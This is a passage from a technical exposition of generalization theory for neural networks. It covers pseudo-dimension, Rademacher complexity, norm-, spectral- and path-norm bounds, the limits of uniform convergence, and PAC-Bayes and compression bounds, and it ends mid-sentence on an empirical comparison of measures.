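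Suppose that for j = 1 the required labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. Read as binary digits, they give the weight a₁ = 0.1011, or 0.6875 in decimal. The first layer holds A such weights, one for each j. Since only the j-th entry of the first list is 1, the weighted sum is a_j, so a single unit retrieves a number that encodes a whole row of labels.

The later layers extract the digits. A steep ReLU ramp tests whether the number is at least 1/2, which gives its leading digit. Doubling the number and subtracting that digit moves the next digit to the front, so 0.6875 becomes 0.375, then 0.75, then 0.5, and the digits come out as 1, 0, 1, 1. At the end, a unit σ(u + v − 1) combines each digit u with the matching entry v of the second list. It outputs 1 only if both are 1, so every digit except the i-th becomes 0.

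Reading one binary digit every few layers gives about L digits for each of about N stored weights, which yields the older lower bound of order NL. Bartlett and colleagues improved this bound by a logarithmic factor by reading r digits at once. They split the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and test in parallel which part contains the stored number. A block that does this takes five layers and about (11 + r)2^r parameters. With a million parameters, a block that reads 12 digits uses about 94,000 and leaves roughly 906,000 for storage. The complete network has eight layers and shatters 10.9 million points.

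The same paper proves that this method can yield at most a constant multiple of N L log(N/L). Reading the last of B binary digits means telling odd whole numbers from even ones up to 2^B, and the answer changes 2^B − 1 times over that range. A piecewise-linear network can oscillate that often only if B is at most of order L log(N/L).

### What the bound gives for a network of ordinary size

For a network with N = 1,000,000 parameters and L = 10 layers, N L log₂ N is about 2 × 10⁸, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Including the constants still leaves the bounds far above 50,000. If the parameters are spread evenly over the ten layers, the effective depth is 5.5 and the explicit upper bound is about 1.2 × 10⁸. The construction with stored digits proves that some networks of this size have a pseudo-dimension of at least 1.1 × 10⁷.

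Whenever the VC dimension is at least n, Γ(n) is 2^n and the bound on the gap is √(2 ln 2), or 118 percentage points, for any n. This bound is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 100 points. With a dimension of 2 × 10⁸, the Sauer–Shelah lemma lowers the bound to 10 points only when n reaches about 340 billion images. Doubling the depth at fixed N doubles both the dimension and the number of images required.

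For real-valued outputs and squared loss, *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar bound, proportional to the square root of the pseudo-dimension divided by n, times a logarithmic factor.

Part of the excess comes from treating weights as exact real numbers. A dimension of 2 × 10⁸ for a million parameters amounts to 200 yes/no labels per parameter. With 32-bit weights, a network of any depth can fit at most 32 labels per parameter, or 32 million points in total. That is still 640 times the size of the training set, so the bound remains too loose to be useful even after accounting for limited precision.

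A larger pseudo-dimension also doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (Fan, Ma and Zhong, 2019) lists two ImageNet classifiers of almost equal size, AlexNet with 61 million parameters in 8 layers and ResNet-152 with 60 million in 152 layers. The product NL of parameters and layers is about 19 times as large for ResNet-152, yet the true label was missing from its five best guesses for only 3.6% of images, compared with 16.4% for AlexNet. This is consistent with the bound, which limits only the generalization gap, because depth can lower the approximation error. The dimension alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a depth.

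### Choosing network size in regression

Pseudo-dimension is most useful in regression theory, where the statistician chooses a network small enough for the bound to be informative. The aim is to estimate an unknown function of d inputs from n noisy measurements. The function has smoothness s, meaning roughly that its first s derivatives are bounded. Yang (2024) analyzes this problem for ReLU networks of width M and depth L in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*.

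The best such network approximates the function with an error of order (ML)^(−2s/d). Squared, as suits a squared loss, this is (ML)^(−4s/d), and it falls as the network grows. The number of parameters is of order M²L, so the pseudo-dimension is of order (ML)² up to a logarithm. The estimation error is of order (ML)²/n. It depends on the dimension over n, not on its square root, because the squared loss allows a sharper argument than uniform convergence. Setting the two errors equal gives

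ML = n^(d/(2d+4s))

with a total squared error of order n^(−2s/(d+2s)), up to logarithms. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors for functions of this kind.

With d = 4 and s = 2, the rule becomes ML = n^(1/4), and the error falls as 1/√n. Leaving out constants, ML should be 10 for 10,000 examples and about 32 for a million. Only the product ML matters, so a network twice as deep and half as wide does equally well with half the parameters.

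*Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Lai, Sun and Wang, 2026) studies still smoother functions, the analytic ones, which equal their own Taylor series around every point. Here the depth enters the exponent of the error while the width enters only the base, so adding layers helps more than adding width.

Pseudo-dimension also limits how small a network can be. Achour and colleagues prove that if a class of target functions is rich, a network class with a small pseudo-dimension must approximate some of them badly. Pseudo-dimension therefore bounds both overfitting and approximation error, and shrinking the network to control overfitting leaves approximation error that no choice of weights can remove.

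These prescriptions are far from practice in two ways. First, the rate is extremely slow in high dimensions. For 784 inputs and s = 2, a hundredfold increase in data lowers the error by only about 2%, so real image classifiers must be using structure beyond smoothness. Second, the recommended networks are tiny, with about 100 parameters for 10,000 examples when d = 4. *Nonparametric regression using over-parameterized shallow ReLU neural networks* (2023) points out that size-based analyses require fewer parameters than examples, whereas practical networks often have many more.

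One way round this is to use a large network in which most weights are zero, so that capacity depends on the number of nonzero weights. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2017) obtains nearly optimal convergence rates with such sparse networks, even though the number of potential parameters exceeds the sample size n, and recommends increasing the depth with n.

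### What the dimension ignores

Pseudo-dimension depends only on the architecture. It has the same value for photographs as for the artificial lists of zeros and ones in the lower-bound proof, because a single shattered set is enough to determine it. Nor does its value depend on whether the training labels are true or random. It covers every setting of the weights, including stored-digit constructions that gradient descent may never find.

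The VC dimension and the pseudo-dimension also don't depend on the size of the weights. Fan and colleagues stress that the class behind the VC dimension contains networks with weights of any magnitude, but capping the weights would not lower either measure. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by 0.01, and adjusting the biases to match, rescales the network's output without changing its sign. Small weights can therefore produce every labelling that large ones can, so the VC dimension stays the same. The pseudo-dimension doesn't change either, since the thresholds can shrink along with the output.

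Small weights do change the outputs, however. The digit-reading network needs weights of about 2^(B+2) to separate neighbouring B-digit numbers, and with small weights its yes and no outputs would barely differ. Shattering ignores how far an output lies from its threshold. Scale-sensitive measures such as Rademacher complexity include that distance, so they can reflect the effect of weight decay.

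## Rademacher complexity: measuring how well a network can fit noise

Rademacher complexity replaces the yes-or-no test of shattering with a score. Attach a random plus or minus sign to each training input, find the function in the class whose outputs follow the signs most closely, and average the result over all draws of the signs:

R̂(H) = E [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ ε_i h(x_i) ]

Each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E is the average over the draws. The signs are independent of the inputs, so a high score means that the class can fit noise.

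A class with a single function has a Rademacher complexity of 0, because on average its outputs agree with random signs as often as they disagree. A class with outputs of +1 and −1 that shatters the n inputs scores 1, the maximum. A class containing only the constants +1 and −1 scores about 0.8/√n, or 0.08 for 100 inputs, because random signs rarely split evenly and one of the constants matches the majority. With two labels instead of ten, the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues would have measured almost exactly this complexity, and networks that memorise every labelling would have scored 1.

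### From random signs to a guarantee

Let G be a class of functions with values between 0 and 1, such as the losses of the networks in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, every g in G satisfies

average on new data ≤ average on the training data + 2R̂(G) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* and lecture notes by Barik and Chhabra (2025) both state the theorem with these constants. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the last term is 0.018, so the guarantee depends mostly on R̂(G).

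The factor of 2 comes from comparing the training sample with a second, hypothetical sample of n examples that represents new data. The gap between the two samples is an average of n differences, one for each pair of examples. Both examples in a pair come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes no probabilities but flips the sign of their difference. Giving the differences random signs therefore doesn't change the expected largest gap, which is at most the sum of two Rademacher complexities, one per sample. The last term accounts for samples whose largest gap is above average. Changing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so the gap is rarely far from its average.

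The theorem applies to losses, so a network's scores must first be converted into them. In a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1, the margin of an example is its score times its label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The ramp loss is 1 for a negative margin, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to a chosen value γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. Every wrong answer has a loss of 1, so an upper bound on the average loss also bounds the error rate. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, applying a function with Lipschitz constant ρ to every output multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most ρ. The ramp loss has Lipschitz constant 1/γ, so R̂(G) ≤ R̂(H)/γ.

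### Linear predictors

Take the functions w·x, with weight vectors no longer than M and inputs no longer than B. For a given draw of signs, the score of w is its dot product with the vector (1/n) Σ ε_i x_i. The best w points the same way as that vector and has the full length M, so

R̂(H) = (M/n) E‖Σ ε_i x_i‖ ≤ (M/n) √(Σ ‖x_i‖²) ≤ MB/√n

The sum Σ ε_i x_i is a random walk with n steps. Its squared length is the sum of the terms ‖x_i‖² and the cross terms ε_i ε_j x_i·x_j, which average to zero because the signs are independent. After n steps of length B, the walk is typically about B√n from its starting point, not Bn.

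The result does not depend on the number of input coordinates. With M = B = 1 and 50,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.0045 whether the inputs have ten coordinates or a million. A linear classifier on a million coordinates can shatter 50,000 points, so its VC bound is vacuous. The norm bound, however, is useful only if the classifier achieves a margin. At γ = 0.1, the error on new data is at most the share of training examples with a margin below 0.1, plus about 10.8 percentage points (2 × 0.0045/0.1 + 0.018).

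### Peeling off one layer at a time

The last layer of a network is a linear predictor acting on the features below it, so the same argument can start there and work downwards. Suppose the Frobenius norm of W_l is at most M_l, and let h be the network without its last layer. Then

R̂(H) ≤ M_L · E max ‖(1/n) Σ ε_i σ(h(x_i))‖ ≤ 2M_L · E max ‖(1/n) Σ ε_i h(x_i)‖

The first step repeats the linear argument. The second removes the ReLU and introduces a factor of 2. The contraction lemma would remove a ReLU from a signed sum without adding a factor, but a length is large whenever the sum is far from zero in either direction. The proof therefore handles the positive and negative cases separately and adds them, which gives the factor of 2 because the two are equally large on average.

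Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, repeated such a step for every layer and arrived at

R̂(H) ≤ 2^(L−1) · B ∏ M_l / √n

where ∏ M_l is the product of the layers' norm limits. Later papers usually quote the factor as 2^L. Width has dropped out, but depth now enters exponentially. Ten layers of norm 1 and 50,000 inputs of length 1 give 2.3, which is vacuous at a margin of 1.

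The bound can avoid depending on width only because the limit applies to a whole layer. Neyshabur and colleagues show that capping the length of each unit's weight vector separately does not control capacity in networks of three or more layers. Replacing a unit with 100 copies and averaging them in the next layer leaves the output unchanged. The averaging unit's 100 weights of 0.01 form a vector of length 0.1, so its weights and output can be scaled up tenfold before it reaches a cap of 1. This possible growth increases without limit as the layer widens.

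### Moving the 2 inside a logarithm

*Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) uses a network with one unit per layer to show that the exponential factor is an artefact of the proof. After the first layer, the network's weights are single numbers, and a ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged. At any depth, the network therefore computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit with a weight vector whose length is the product of the layers' norms, so its complexity cannot double with every layer.

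Their remedy is to peel inside an exponential. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality (the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average) gives

n R̂(H) ≤ (1/λ) ln E max exp( λ Σ ε_i h(x_i) )

Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but the factors now pile up inside the logarithm, and ln 2^L is only L ln 2. The result is a term L ln 2/λ, which shrinks as λ grows, plus a term for the random walk of the inputs, which grows with λ. Choosing λ to balance them gives

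R̂(H) ≤ B ( √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 ) ∏ M_l / √n

The table compares the two bounds for ten layers, 50,000 examples and inputs of length 1.

| Frobenius norm of each layer | Product of norms | Bound with 2^(L−1) | Bound with √L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.021 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 0.055 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 132 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,345 | 21.6 |

At a margin of 1, the term 2R̂ reaches 100 percentage points when each layer's norm is about 1.37. This limit is strict, because even the identity matrix that copies 100 units to the next layer has a Frobenius norm of 10.

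### Removing depth, and what remains

Limiting every layer's Frobenius norm to 1 restricts a deep network more than it may seem to. Suppose the activations are the identity and each layer only rescales its units separately. If a layer divides its norm equally between two units, each weight is 0.71, and after ten such layers each unit carries 1/32 of its original signal. To preserve most of the signal, every layer must put nearly all its weight on the same unit.

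Golowich and colleagues extend this to general networks. If the product of Frobenius norms is bounded and the network's output is not negligible, at least one of the early weight matrices is close to rank one, which means that it passes on little more than a single number. Everything after that layer is then a function of one variable with a limited slope, and such functions add little capacity however many layers compute them. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the bound becomes

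R̂(H) ≲ B ∏ M_l · min{ √( ln(∏ M_l / Γ) ) / n^(1/4), √(L/n) }

where Γ is a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. The first term does not depend on depth or width, provided that ∏ M_l and ∏ M_l / Γ both stay below a constant as the network grows. Golowich and colleagues call this condition quite restrictive in practice. The rate is also slower, because halving n^(−1/4) takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. With 50,000 examples, the depth-free term is the smaller one only beyond roughly 224 layers, and the omitted logarithms push that point further out.

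The product of norms is harder to remove. Suppose all n inputs are the same vector of length B, and the network sends it through one unit per layer. Its output can then be anything from 0 to B ∏ M_l. The network fits random signs best by giving the largest output when the signs sum to a positive number and 0 otherwise, for an average score of about 0.4 B ∏ M_l / √n. For ten layers of norm 2 and 50,000 examples, that is 1.8. The upper bound of 21.6 is loose, but a bound that uses only the lengths of the inputs and the norms of the layers cannot fall below 1.8, so a tighter proof would not make it informative.

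Golowich and colleagues prove a more general lower bound, which also shows that when only spectral norms are limited, a factor of the square root of the width remains in the bound. Their proof uses data and a loss chosen for the purpose. Beyond one layer, it also needs an activation that does not act on each unit separately, so it does not strictly cover ReLU networks.

A limit on the sum of all squared weights still allows the same product of layer norms to be large. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make their norms equal without changing the function, so a total of 40 over ten layers allows a norm of 2 in each and a product of 1,024. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that capacity under such a limit can grow exponentially with depth.

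Other work removes or reduces the explicit depth factor by changing the function class. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) gives a bound with no such factor for networks whose weights stay near their random starting values, where earlier analyses usually had a factor exponential in L. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures the complexity of functions rather than particular weight matrices, and gives an explicit factor of about √L in the favourable case and L otherwise.

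In *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, Truong (2022) makes the stronger claim that the complexity of convolutional ReLU networks does not depend on depth, and reports bounds below 1 on handwritten digits when there are few classes. However, the lemma for the ReLU replaces σ(h) with a larger class that also contains |h|. Removing an absolute value is the step that introduces peeling's factor of 2, so the depth-free claim needs caution.

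### Covering numbers and spectral norms

Peeling gives a bound that multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, which combine a layer's stretching in all directions. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) gives a bound that instead multiplies spectral norms, which measure only a layer's largest stretch in any one direction.

They use covering numbers. A cover is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class lies within some distance of a member on the training inputs. The simple bound for finite classes then applies to the cover, and combining covers at finer and finer distances gives a bound on the Rademacher complexity. In a network, one covers the first layer's possible outputs, then the second's, and so on. An error made in an early layer grows by at most the spectral norms of the layers after it. Up to logarithms,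 the result is

R̂(H) ≲ (B ∏ ‖W_l‖ / √n) · ( Σ (‖W_l‖₂,₁ / ‖W_l‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here ‖W_l‖ is the spectral norm, and ‖W_l‖₂,₁ adds up the lengths of the weight vectors of the layer's units.

Which bound is smaller depends on how the weight in each layer is spread across its units. With ten layers and 50,000 examples, if each layer has the norms of a matrix that copies 100 units, the covering bound is about 14, leaving out logarithms, and the √L bound is about 200 million. If all the weight in each layer belongs to one unit and has norm 1, the covering bound is 0.14 and the √L bound is 0.021. The ratio inside the covering bound's sum is never below 1, so that bound grows at least as fast as L^(3/2) and becomes trivial at a depth of order n^(1/3), about 37 layers here.

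Doubling every weight in a ten-layer network without biases multiplies every margin by 1,024 but changes no prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that a valid bound must therefore compare the margin with the product of the norms, which also grows by a factor of 1,024.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested this ratio on AlexNet, trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with both true and random labels. The bound, the Lipschitz constants and the excess error rose and fell together. The measure therefore reflects the greater difficulty of fitting random labels, which pseudo-dimension cannot do.

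### Path norms

Multiplying layer norms can greatly overstate how much a network amplifies its input, because the product ignores how the layers connect. For example, a network might have one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The first hidden unit has an incoming weight of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0.01, and the second has 0.01 and 100. The weights along each path from input to output multiply to 1, so the two paths add up to 2. The largest sum of incoming weights is 100 in the hidden layer and 100.01 in the output layer, so the product of the layer norms is about 10,000.

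The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from input to output, then adds up the absolute values of these products, which gives 2 here. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant does not change the path norm. It is never larger than the corresponding product of layer norms, and it can be zero while that product is arbitrarily large.

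*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the path norm to ReLU networks with skip connections, biases and pooling, though not attention. The paper bounds the expected generalisation gap by 4σC/n times the Lipschitz constant of the loss times the largest path norm in the class. The factor σ is about √n when the inputs are of ordinary size, and C grows roughly as √L. The theorem assumes independent examples and no biases in the max-pooling units.

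The formula makes the bound computable for networks used in practice. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, the factor 4σC/n is at most 0.088, so the bound is informative if the path norm is no more than about 10. The actual path norm was 1.3 × 10³⁰. For the deeper ResNets, the sum exceeded the largest number the 32-bit format can store.

Most of this excess comes from assuming that all routes are active on the same input and contribute with the same sign. Pruning small weights and retraining reduced the path norm to about 10¹⁷ after 19 rounds, and for the first 11 rounds the pruned network was more accurate on test images than the original. The path norm is still far too large to be useful, and products of layer norms would be no better.

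Bounds are better for networks with one hidden layer. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses a path norm that accounts for the starting weights to obtain a bound that grows only logarithmically with width. A lower bound matches it up to a constant factor, and in experiments the guarantee was below 1 even for networks with far more parameters than examples.

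### Low-rank weights

A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, about 20,000 numbers are enough to specify it. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) use this structure in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*. They split each weight matrix into the part with large singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions) and the remainder. They count the parameters of the first part, since it has low rank, and bound the remainder through its norm, since its entries are small.

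A number p between 0 and 2 for each layer sets the balance. The bound includes the product of spectral norms with exponent 2p/(p + 2), so the product disappears at p = 0, apart from logarithms, and has exponent 1 at p = 2. The bound holds for all choices of p at once, so one can pick the best after training.

At p = 0, the number of examples required is of order width × rank × L², compared with width² × L² from counting all parameters. For ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, that is a million against 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even the smaller number is twenty times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The theorem assumes a bounded loss with a limited slope, and the gain depends on training producing weight matrices of nearly low rank. There is some reason to expect this in deep networks. In a network without activations, the smallest sum of squared weights that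 produces a given overall matrix depends on the sum of that matrix's singular values raised to the power 2/L. As L grows, this second sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the matrix's rank.

### Transformers and the 1/n rate

The pseudo-dimension bounds for Transformers grow with the sequence length T, but limiting the norms of the weights can remove that dependence. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which the complexity of multi-layer attention grew only logarithmically with T, and a later bound by Trauger and Tewari that does not depend on T when the sum of the weights' absolute values is limited.

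Those bounds shrink as 1/√n. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for 1/n with a variant called offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty from the score:

E [ max over g of (1/n) Σ ( ε_i g(x_i) − β g(x_i)² ) ]

Constant functions show why the penalty helps. With values limited to between −1 and 1, their ordinary complexity is about 0.8/√n. With the penalty, the best constant for a given draw is the mean of the signs divided by 2β, and the average score is 1/(4βn), even with no limit on the constants. For β = 1 and 50,000 examples, the average score is 0.000005, while the ordinary complexity is 0.0036. In the Transformer theorem, g is the amount by which a network's loss exceeds that of the best network in the class, so the penalty falls on networks far from the best one, and the noise only has to be small among networks close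 to it.

The faster rate applies to the excess risk, the difference in expected loss between the trained network and the best possible one, and does not directly bound the generalisation gap. It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest training loss in the class, whereas the bounds from peeling, covering numbers and path norms hold for any network that training returns. Li and colleagues also assume inputs and weights of limited size, a loss with limited slope, and normalisation after each layer. For inputs with occasional extreme values, their rate is slower than 1/n.

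They give two versions for deep Transformers. The first is based on the ranks of the weight matrices and is of order 1/n times a sum over the ranks, up to logarithms. The second is based on norms and looks unreliable, because it takes the logarithm of a quantity that, according to the lemma behind it, is already the logarithm of a covering number. Without the second logarithm, the same argument gives a rate of only n^(−1/3), which is slower than 1/√n.

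### Constraining a ResNet18

According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, bounds based on Rademacher complexity are rarely below 1 for real networks. They can still show how much of a network's capacity a task requires. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng et al., NeurIPS 2022) looked for the tightest norm limits under which a ResNet18 classifies new images as well as an unconstrained one.

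They extended the covering-number bound to convolutions and skip connections and, during training, limited the two quantities that mainly determine it. These are each layer's Lipschitz constant and the distance of its weights from their starting values, measured in a version of the (2,1) norm for convolutions. Every fifteenth training step, the algorithm moved the weights to a nearby point that satisfied both limits. They left out batch-normalisation layers because their effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to control. The test errors are higher than usual for a ResNet18 because the network lacked these layers and was trained on unaltered images.

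In the table, the Lipschitz constant is the median over the layers, and capacity is the norm-based bound on the Rademacher complexity.

| Dataset and training | Lipschitz constant | Training error | Test error | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, free | 1.63 | 0% | 24% | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-10, constrained | 0.80 | 6% | 21% | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
| CIFAR-100, free | 2.17 | 0% | 54% | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
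| CIFAR-100, constrained | 0.80 | 36% | 52% | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| Tiny ImageNet, free | 3.05 | 0% | 62% | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| Tiny ImageNet, constrained | 0.80 | 41% | 62% | 8.9 × 10⁸ |

The datasets have 10, 100 and 200 classes. Without limits, capacity rose by a factor of 4,500 from the easiest task to the hardest. With limits, it rose by a factor of five, and test error was the same or slightly lower on all three datasets, with no improvement on the hardest. The constrained networks no longer fitted their training data exactly. The generalisation gap fell from 54 to 16 points on CIFAR-100 and from 62 to 21 on Tiny ImageNet, almost entirely because training error rose.

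Graf and colleagues chose the limits by looking at the test images, which slightly favours the constrained networks. They consider this acceptable because they wanted to find out what is feasible. A second bound, which depends mainly on the number of parameters, barely changed. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 880 to 780, while the norm-based bound fell by a factor of more than 50.

Even the lowest norm-based value, 1.8 × 10⁸, is vacuous. The whole network's Lipschitz constant can be large even when every layer's is 0.8, because a residual block adds its input to its output. A block with two such layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.64, and ResNet18 chains eight blocks.

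## Why capacity bounds do not predict the overfitting of trained networks

A uniform convergence bound must hold for every function in the hypothesis class. For the Inception architecture of Zhang and colleagues, that class includes the network that memorised random labels, which had a generalisation gap of about 90 points. The gap for the network trained on true labels was only about 14 points. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of training examples must be at least 90 points or so for both networks, so it cannot distinguish the one that only memorised from the one that learned something useful.

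A bound can do better only by using more information, such as the size of the trained weights, the training algorithm or the data. Norm-based bounds use the size of the weights, so in effect they cover only the much smaller class of networks whose norms are no larger than the trained network's.

### A class that contains only trained networks

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the training set size n. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43, or by a factor of 2.7 with ten times as much data. The product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the norm-based bounds grew as n^0.68, or by a factor of 4.8 with ten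 times as much data. This happened when the network updated its weights after each example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Bounds based on counting parameters, though vacuous, shrink as n grows.

Shrinking the function class does not always repair a capacity bound. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which uniform convergence fails even for the smallest class that still covers the trained network. This class contains only the functions that the training algorithm returns on typical training sets.

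Each input in the example has two parts. A few coordinates carry the signal 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other D coordinates hold Gaussian noise with a total squared length of about 32, and D is much larger than n. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal parts then all point the same way, while the noise parts form a random sum.

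For a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the margin, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D is 10,000 times n, the standard deviation is 0.32, so the classifier is almost never wrong. For a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which raises the margin by about 32, to about 36.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and labels the same, produces a mirrored set. The margin on this set is 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. But the mirrored set is as likely to be drawn as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

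A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all training sets remain along with their mirror images. The class then contains a classifier with almost no error on new data and 100% error on one of the remaining training sets. The bound must be at least as large as that difference, so it is close to 100 percentage points, although the real gap between training and test error is close to zero. The Rademacher bound for linear predictors is no tighter. The weights have length about 6√n and the inputs about 5.7, so at a margin of 36 the bound on the gap is about 190 points for every n.

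Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same thing in an ordinary network. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n between 4,096 and 65,536 examples. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally probable sample, and the network misclassified all of these points. Its decision boundary ran between the spheres in most places, but around each training point it bulged far enough to include the nearby part of the other sphere. They conjecture that deep networks in general generalise because their boundaries are simple on a large scale, and that uniform convergence fails because the same boundaries are intricate on a small scale.

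The example does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Its failure is also in the harmless direction, as the forum post *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* notes, since the classifier has low error on new data and high error on the mirrored sample. A bound on only the harmful direction might avoid this failure, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, do not. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) finds a failure in the harmful direction, in two-layer networks whose margin is close to the largest possible. Such a network also fits a specially constructed "opposite" dataset, yet does badly on new examples from the distribution that produced that dataset.

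### Repairing uniform convergence

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, kept uniform convergence but applied it only to functions with zero training error. This avoids the mirrored-set problem, because a classifier that gets every mirrored example wrong does not interpolate that set. They studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. With high probability, every interpolating weight vector of length at most B satisfies

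test error ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · E‖x‖² / n

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input and γ shrinks as n grows. Fitting noise of variance σ² requires weights whose length grows with √n, but the bound divides B² by n, so the growth does no damage. For the shortest interpolating vector, the bound approaches σ² under suitable conditions, and no predictor can have a lower error than that. The leading factor has to be 1 for this to work, since a factor of 2 would give 2σ² and hide the fact that interpolation was harmless. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) extends the result to predictors that do not quite interpolate, and so covers every strength of regularisation at once. Both results depend on Gaussian data and linear models.

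*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) instead compares the trained predictor with a surrogate, a similar predictor from a well-behaved class. In linear regression, the surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the training data with the label noise removed. The gap of the trained predictor equals the gap of the surrogate plus the differences between the two in test error and training error. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's gap, but the differences have to be bounded by other arguments. Removing the label noise requires knowing it, so the surrogate can be used in proofs but not computed in practice.

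### Scoring the trained network itself

PAC-Bayes bounds assign a complexity to a probability distribution over networks. Before seeing the data, one fixes a distribution P over the weights, called the prior. After training, one picks another distribution Q, usually the trained weights plus random noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, a common version of the bound gives, for every Q,

average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

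The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q is from P. If both are Gaussian with the same standard deviation s for every weight, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s². If the trained weights lie 10 units from the prior's centre and n is 50,000, the square root in the bound is 0.22 with s = 0.1 and 0.45 with s = 0.05. A network that tolerates more noise in its weights without making more training errors allows a larger s, which makes the bound tighter. Researchers call such a solution flat, and one that tolerates little noise sharp.

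In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for neural networks by searching over Gaussian distributions of the weights for the one with the lowest bound, as Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) recount in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) point out in a blog post that this guarantee covers the network with noise added to its weights, not the original network. Bounds on the original network are large and depend on the parameter count.

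Compression bounds use a code instead of noise. If a code fixed in advance can describe a trained network in k bits, Wilson's weighted version of the finite-class bound applies with P(h) = 2^(−k). To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points from 50,000 examples, k must be no more than about 1,440 bits, the size of 45 ordinary 32-bit weights. Researchers get descriptions this short by letting training adjust only a few directions in weight space and then rounding the result coarsely.

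The permitted k grows in proportion to n, which helps with language models because their training sets are large. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, covering models with up to 849 million parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts every token (a word or piece of a word) as a data point instead of every document. With more data points, the models need less compression, and the bounds were non-vacuous for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2. In both papers the bounds apply to the compressed model.

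Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) explains that the most common version, uniform stability, is of limited use here because it does not depend on the data and is therefore the same for true and random labels.

### Do the measures rank networks correctly?

A vacuous bound would still be useful if networks with higher bounds had larger generalisation gaps. Jiang and colleagues tested this for 40 measures on 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) with three values each. Training stopped when the average loss reached 0.01, so that a measure could not predict the gap just by tracking differences in training loss. Repeated runs and a second dataset,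 of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

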